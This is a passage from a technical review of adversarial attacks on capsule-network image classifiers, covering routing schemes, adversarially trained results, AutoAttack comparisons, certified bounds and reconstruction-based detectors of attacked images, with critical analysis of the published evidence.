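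Their scaled-distance-agreement routing makes two changes. It first shortens every vote that is longer than the output of the capsule casting it. It then computes the scores from the distance between the vote and the higher capsule's output:

$$b_{ij} = t_i\,\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}-\mathbf{v}_j\| , \qquad t_i = -\,\frac{\log\big(0.9\,(J-1)\big)-\log 0.1}{0.5\,\max_j\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}-\mathbf{v}_j\|} ,$$

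where $J$ is the number of higher capsules. Since $t_i$ is negative, the nearest capsule gets the highest score. The scaling is there because plain distances barely separate the candidates. No distance can exceed 2, so with ten higher capsules the largest possible coupling coefficient would be 0.45, and with 128 it would be 0.05. With the scaling, suppose one of ten higher capsules lies at distance 0.5 from its vote and the other nine at distance 1. Then $t_i = -8.8$, the scores are −4.4 and −8.8, and the nearest capsule gets 90% of the vote. On Peer and colleagues' scale for how selectively capsules distribute their votes, trained networks with this routing scored 0.47 to 0.49, well above both older procedures.

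Peer and colleagues then trained this network adversarially, using 40 PGD steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. These are its accuracies in per cent at budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Data set | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.37 / 94.40 / 41.99 | 97.10 / 92.40 / 20.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.49 / 65.16 / 12.75 | 71.63 / 59.01 / 1.89 |
| smallNORB | 80.01 / 75.77 / 64.04 | 64.58 / 34.89 / 18.72 |

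At a budget of 0.3, PGD left the networks with dynamic and EM routing almost no accuracy, far below the network with the new routing. But the paper describes adversarial training only for the network with the new routing, and the near-zero accuracies of the other two are what one would expect without it. The effects of routing and training are therefore confounded, and the training could account for the whole difference. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CNN, which had no capsules, kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST at the same budget, even under PGD with many restarts. Testing a network with dynamic routing and adversarial training, and another with the new routing and ordinary training, would have separated the two effects.

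Peer and colleagues also argue that their network is more robust than that CNN under very strong attacks, because it kept 20.11% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5 and the CNN kept none. But 20.11% can't be the network's true robust accuracy. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit plain grey, and no single answer is right for more than 11.35% of the MNIST test images, the share of 1s. PGD must therefore have missed errors on at least 8.8% of the images. One reason may be that the attack's 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4 from where it starts.

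On smallNORB with a perturbation budget of 0.3, FGSM missed errors on at least 41% of the images, so a single-step attack was not a reliable test of this network's robustness, even after training on PGD images.

Peer and colleagues also started from random images and adjusted the pixels until a chosen output capsule became active. With dynamic routing, a few scattered pixels were enough to bring each Fashion-MNIST capsule to an activation of 0.99. With their own network, the images came to resemble clothes, and the activations were lower, between 0.59 and 0.93 after 15,000 training steps. This suggests that their network relies on more visible features, but adversarial training could also have caused this.

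### Capsule networks trained without a convolutional rival

*RobCaps* reports adversarial training of DeepCaps using PGD with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.005. The trained network kept more accuracy than ordinary DeepCaps under PGD on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average image change needed by the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.34 to 0.84 and lowered the attack's fooling rate from 100% to 96.6%. The effect was small on GTSRB, where the average change rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and the fooling rate fell from 98.8% to 98.6%. Marchisio and colleagues did not train ResNet-20 or their plain CNN in the same way, so the experiment does not show whether DeepCaps gains more from adversarial training than a CNN would.

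The same gap limits *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Dai and Xiong, 2022). A stacked capsule autoencoder learns without labels. It breaks an image into part capsules and assembles these into object capsules without routing. A simple clustering step then classifies the image. Since there are no labels to train on, Dai and Xiong trained the network to reconstruct the clean image from an attacked one. Before that, they used distillation, training the network to give the same output for an attacked image as an ordinarily trained "teacher" gives for the clean image.

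The attack is designed to switch off the object capsules that were most active on the original image. With an $L_2$ budget of 4 on MNIST, it reduced the undefended network's accuracy to below 1%. After both stages of training, accuracy under attack was 82.14% with the better of two classifiers, and accuracy on clean images was 95.85%, down from 97.63%. Replacing the distillation stage with ordinary training reduced accuracy under attack to 51.90%. On Fashion-MNIST, the fully trained network's accuracy was about 37% under attack and only about 60% on clean images.

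An $L_2$ change of 4 is large for MNIST, so 82% would be a good result if the attack is strong. It may not be, because it works by lowering the total activity of certain capsules. An error requires only that the image end up in a different cluster, and there may be easier ways to cause that. Dai and Xiong ran no other attack on the defended networks.

They also mention two earlier attempts to protect networks with dynamic routing. Li and colleagues used adversarial training, while Garg and colleagues added thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Athalye and colleagues had found obfuscated gradients in thermometer encoding, so results that rely on it need to be tested with an attack designed for it.

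### AutoAttack and the current leaders

For conventional networks, most of these disputes about attack settings now have a customary answer. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists them:

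- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- Targeted Auto-PGD with a loss called the Difference of Logits Ratio.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

The second attack's loss deals with overconfident networks. In its untargeted form, it is

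$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 4 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-6/8 = -0.75$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged, so a network can't flatten this loss merely by becoming more confident. It doesn't correct for squashing, however, so anyone running AutoAttack on a capsule network would do well to convert the lengths first, as Michels and colleagues did, and to run Vote-Attack alongside it.

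According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. It gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built sets of attacks automatically, each time adding the attack that fooled the most additional images per step of computation. They tested the resulting attacks on 45 top defences from RobustBench and found more errors than any earlier evaluation in 29 of them.

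Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 98 networks that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, practically the same as Gu and colleagues' 0.031. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The best network, a WideResNet-94-16 combined with a technique called MeanSparse, reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. A WideResNet-94-16 is a residual CNN with 94 layers that are 16 times as wide as those of the basic design. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different entry with the same architecture first, and the networks it lists in fifth, ninth and 43rd place are also WideResNets.

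Gu and colleagues' capsule network kept about 44% accuracy under a weaker test, more than 30 points behind the leader, but the leader is a far larger network and benefits from several more years of work on training methods. A fairer comparison is with the PreactResNet-18 in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a close relative of ResNet-18. With plain ten-step PGD training, it kept 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Gu and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept only 43.91% under PGD, so their training recipe was probably not the best available for either network. It is unknown whether capsule networks would gain as much from a better recipe.

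No capsule network appears to have a published AutoAttack result. *OrthCaps* compared its capsule design with a seven-layer CNN and a CNN with orthogonal filters, but only under PGD.

### Certified bounds

Gu and colleagues proposed certificates as a next step. A verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and its rivals over all permitted changes, and certifies the image if this bound is positive. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that true robust accuracy lies between the share of images that the verifier certifies and the accuracy under attack. Suppose a CNN has a certified share of 30% and 44% accuracy under attack, while a capsule network has 46% and 50%. The capsule network would be more robust regardless of any attacks invented later. If the two ranges overlapped, they would not show which network was more robust. Loose bounds make overlap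 more likely because the verifier then fails to certify images on which the network is robust.

No certified bounds for capsule networks appear to exist either, and routing would make them hard to compute. An ordinary layer has fixed weights, so an input between 0.8 and 1.0 with a weight of 0.5 contributes between 0.4 and 0.5. In dynamic routing, the weight also depends on the image. If the weight can lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a simple verifier has to allow a vote in the same range as that input to contribute between 0.08 and 0.9, and the range widens again in each round. The equal-weight version of DeepCaps would avoid this problem, but a verifier would still have to bound the effect of squashing in every layer.

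## Detecting attacked images by reconstruction

A classifier's wrong answer does less harm if the classifier also flags the image as probably tampered with. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed doing this with the decoder, the part of a capsule network that reconstructs the image during training. They wanted to make up for the weakness found earlier that year, when capsule networks did no better than CNNs against images crafted to fool another network. Detecting attacks is separate from classifying attacked images correctly, because a network that is easy to fool might still detect most attacks.

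### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

After classifying an image, the network passes only the capsule of the predicted class to the decoder. If the network has recognised a clean 6, the decoder draws a similar 6. Suppose an attacker alters the 6 slightly, so that the network answers "1". The picture still looks like a 6 to a person, but the decoder now works from the capsule for 1 and draws something closer to a 1. The detector measures the distance between the image $x$ and its reconstruction,

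$$d(x) = \|\,r(\mathbf{v}_{f(x)}) - x\,\|_2 ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $r$ is the decoder, and flags the image if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

Frosst and colleagues set $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images, so setting it requires no knowledge of any attack. Out of 1,000 such images, the detector passes 950 and wrongly flags 50, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose someone attacks 1,000 images, the network misclassifies 900, and 300 of those 900 have distances below $\theta$. The attack's success rate is 90%. Its undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that both fool the classifier and escape the detector, is 30%.

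The undetected rate depends on the classifier as well as the detector. If a second network misclassifies only 400 of the 1,000 images and its detector misses 300 of those, its undetected rate is also 30%. But its detector catches only a quarter of the successful attacks, while the first network's detector catches two thirds. Gradient masking in the classifier can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

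*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, the 2019 successor to *DARCCC*, introduced this measure and reported the main comparison. The two CNNs in that comparison had the same decoder and number of parameters as the capsule network. The "masked" CNN divides its last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class, uses the sum of each group as the class score, and passes only the predicted class's group to the decoder. The "unmasked" CNN passes the whole layer to the decoder.

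No network consistently did best against ordinary attacks. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, untargeted PGD fooled all three networks on at least 99% of the images, but all three detectors caught every one. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the capsule network did worst, with an undetected rate of 51%, compared with 24% for the masked CNN and 34% for the unmasked one. It did best on SVHN, with a rate of 68%, compared with 89% for the masked CNN and 92% for the unmasked one.

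A test without an attacker, which gradient masking can't affect, suggests that some of the difference is real. On digits with altered contrast, the capsule network misclassified 92% of the images but flagged every mistake, while the undetected rate was 32.6% for the masked CNN and 49.4% for the unmasked one. But on most of the other 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and rotation, the three networks had similar undetected rates.

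### An attacker who knows about the detector

A white-box attacker also knows the decoder and can try to keep the reconstruction error low. The 2019 paper tested this with an attack called R-PGD, which takes two steps in each iteration:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y)\big) ,$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\, d(x+\delta)\big) .$$

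The first step pushes the image towards a wrong answer and the second brings it closer to its reconstruction. With $c = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.75$, the steps move each pixel by 0.0075 and 0.0025. A pixel moves by 0.01 if they agree and by 0.005 if they conflict. The researchers tuned $\beta$ for each network and data set to get the highest undetected rate. These are the success rates followed by the undetected rates, in per cent:

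| Data set | R-PGD attack | Capsules | Masked CNN | Unmasked CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Targeted | 50.7 / 33.7 | 98.6 / 68.1 | 95.5 / 71.2 |
| MNIST | Untargeted | 88.1 / 37.9 | 99.4 / 87.7 | 95.1 / 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Targeted | 53.7 / 29.8 | 78.1 / 72.0 | 94.6 / 88.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Untargeted | 84.9 / 75.5 | 91.5 / 86.0 | 98.9 / 90.0 |
| SVHN | Targeted | 82.0 / 79.2 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.5 / 99.3 |
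| SVHN | Untargeted | 98.9 / 97.5 | 99.9 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 99.9 |

(For the masked CNN under the targeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, the paper's summary table has 89.8 / 84.4. Its full table lists that pair under a different attack, so the summary probably contains a copying error.)

The capsule network has the lowest undetected rate in every row, but on SVHN it detects almost nothing and leads by only two points under the untargeted attack. The reason for its lead also varies. In the targeted attack on MNIST, the two detectors were about equally good: 66% of successful attacks on the capsule network went undetected, compared with 69% for the masked CNN. Nearly the whole gap between their undetected rates, 33.7% and 68.1%, arose because R-PGD reached its target class half as often on the capsule network. In the untargeted attack on MNIST, 43% of successful attacks on the capsule network went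 undetected, compared with 88% for the masked CNN, so the capsule network's detector did catch a larger share.

R-PGD is probably not the strongest attack of its kind. It keeps lowering the reconstruction error even when the error is below the threshold, which uses budget that could go toward fooling the classifier. An attacker could instead check at each iteration which of the two conditions the image still fails and optimize only for that one.

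The paper also reports that attacks transferred poorly to the capsule network. On MNIST, untargeted R-PGD images computed on a substitute network had an undetected rate of 2.4% against the capsule network, compared with 24.9% for the masked CNN and 8.9% for the unmasked one. But each substitute had the same architecture as its target, so the capsule network was tested only on images computed on another capsule network. In Gu, Wu and Tresp's transfer test, images computed on a CNN were far more effective against capsule networks. Frosst and colleagues used a CNN as the source, but only with FGSM.

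### The same detector when the votes are attacked

Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST with the original CapsNet design and both kinds of CNN. They ran the detection-aware PGD attack once in its usual form and once with Vote-Attack, which computes the class scores before routing, in the first step:

| Network | Target of the attack | Success rate | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
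| Unmasked CNN | Output | 100% | 92.1% |
| Masked CNN | Output | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Capsules | Output | 89.7% | 78.2% |
| Capsules | Votes | 95.6% | 86.1% |

The capsule network leads the masked CNN by 3 points when the attack targets the output, but trails it by 4.9 points when the attack targets the votes. The detector doesn't explain the 3-point lead, since 87% of the successful attacks on the capsule network's output escaped detection, compared with 84% for the masked CNN.

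This removes the evidence for a capsule advantage on Fashion-MNIST. The capsule network and the masked CNN both do better than the unmasked CNN, which suggests that the improvement comes from showing the decoder only the predicted class.

Vote-Attack replaces only the first of the two steps. The decoder takes its input from the final capsules, so the gradient of the reconstruction error still passes through routing. An attack that avoided this might raise the capsule network's figure and change the order again.

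On the other two data sets, Gu and colleagues tested only capsule networks. Attacking the votes raised the undetected rate from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. The 2019 paper found its largest advantage for capsule networks on MNIST, but nobody appears to have checked whether a matching CNN would still do worse there. The 2019 figures are not a substitute for that test, because the two experiments had different results even for ordinary PGD on the capsule network's output, which went undetected on 33.1% of the MNIST images in one and on none in the other.

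Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, tried the detector against a different threat, a visible patch covering 40% of the image. They compared a modified AlexNet, an early deep CNN, with a matrix capsule network and with an improved version of it, and trained the patches to keep the reconstruction error low as well. The table shows how often the most effective of these patches fooled the classifier and escaped detection:

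| Data set | CNN | Matrix capsules | Improved matrix capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 2.6% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |

On MNIST, both capsule networks flagged more than 80% of the patched images and the CNN only 8%, but the patches rarely fooled any of the networks. On SVHN, the CNN did best because its classifier was much harder to fool. The networks were less evenly matched on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy ranged from 68% for the original matrix capsules to 81% for the CNN.

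### Attacks that change what the image shows

An undetected attack isn't always a failure of the detector. If an attacker changes a 5 until people also read it as a 0, the answer "0" is reasonable. Frosst and colleagues noticed that many successful attacks on their capsule network looked like the target class. However, the attack's perturbation budget grew with the number of steps, and 100 steps of 0.01 can take a pixel from black to white, so the attacker could draw a new digit.

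The 2019 paper found the same effect on SVHN, with a perturbation budget of 25/255, in a random sample of successful, undetected attacks. The effect was rare for the two CNNs. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's success against the capsule network also depended strongly on how similar the original and target classes looked, which was not true of the CNNs. The researchers concluded that capsule networks use features closer to those people use, but they relied on their own inspection of the images.

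Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, made this effect the aim of the defence. An attack is "deflected" if the only way to fool the network unnoticed is to make the image resemble the target class. They combined three detectors and flagged an image if any one of them objected:

- The original detector compares the reconstruction error with a threshold.
- The local-best detector checks whether another class's capsule gives a closer reconstruction than the winning one.
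- The cycle-consistency detector feeds the reconstruction back into the network and checks whether the predicted class stays the same.

The last of these needs an added training loss that rewards consistent answers. Without that loss, it wrongly flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The network for SVHN used only one routing round, with equal weights, so agreement between votes can't explain its results.

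Qin and colleagues attacked this system with CC-PGD, which adds the cycle-consistency check to the second step of R-PGD. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, 28.9% of the targeted attacks succeeded undetected. Two earlier detectors had let through about 98% of attacks designed for them.

Much of that difference came from the classifier. CC-PGD reached its target class on only 46.8% of the images, and 62% of those successful attacks escaped all three detectors. Ordinary PGD, with no detector to evade, reached its target only 49.3% of the time. Gu and colleagues' targeted PGD attack had likewise done far worse against a capsule network than against ResNet-18. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 22% of the CIFAR-10 images even though it sets no limit on the size of the change, which is a further sign that the attacks were failing to find errors that exist.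 PGD did reach 100% success once the budget exceeded 50/255, so its gradients were of some use.

To test deflection, the researchers asked people recruited online to label SVHN digits, five people per image. People read 69.7% of the attacks that transferred from a substitute network and escaped detection as the target class, compared with 14.3% of transferred PGD attacks on a CNN. White-box attacks on the capsule network resembled the target class less often than transferred ones.

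This is good evidence that many of the undetected images had changed their apparent class, but weaker evidence that capsules were responsible. The CNN had the same architecture apart from the capsule layer, but the attacks on it didn't have to evade any detector. Matching a reconstruction of the target class may itself push an image towards that class, whatever network the decoder is attached to. Running CC-PGD on a CNN with the same decoder, training and detectors would have tested this. The effect was also less dependable on photographs. Qin and colleagues show deflected CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 25/255 but acknowledge that attacked images from that data set don't reliably resemble the target class.

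No independent attack on the three-detector network appears to have been published, but the result can also be judged using a theorem from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021). By that theorem, a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can serve as a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. If an attacker moves a clean image by at most $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts the attacked image, the classifier uses the label the detector gives it. If the detector rejects the attacked image, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the clean image lies within that distance. Any accepted image is within $\epsilon$ of the clean one, so its label is correct.

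Tramèr found that the reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which makes those results suspicious. The capsule detectors were not among the 14, but the same calculation can be applied to them. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, subtracting the 5% of false alarms, the 28.9% of undetected attacks and the 7.4% error on clean images from 100% leaves 58.7%. That would imply a classifier with 58.7% robust accuracy at half that budget, 4/255. Conventional adversarially trained classifiers had already reached about 79% at 4/255, so the capsule result is believable by this standard.

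The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 can be turned into a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, which rejects an image whenever some change of up to 4/255 would alter the classifier's answer. In principle, conventional networks therefore already offered better detection than the capsule system. But determining exactly whether such a change exists would take far too long in practice, whereas the capsule system needs only a reconstruction and a second classification.
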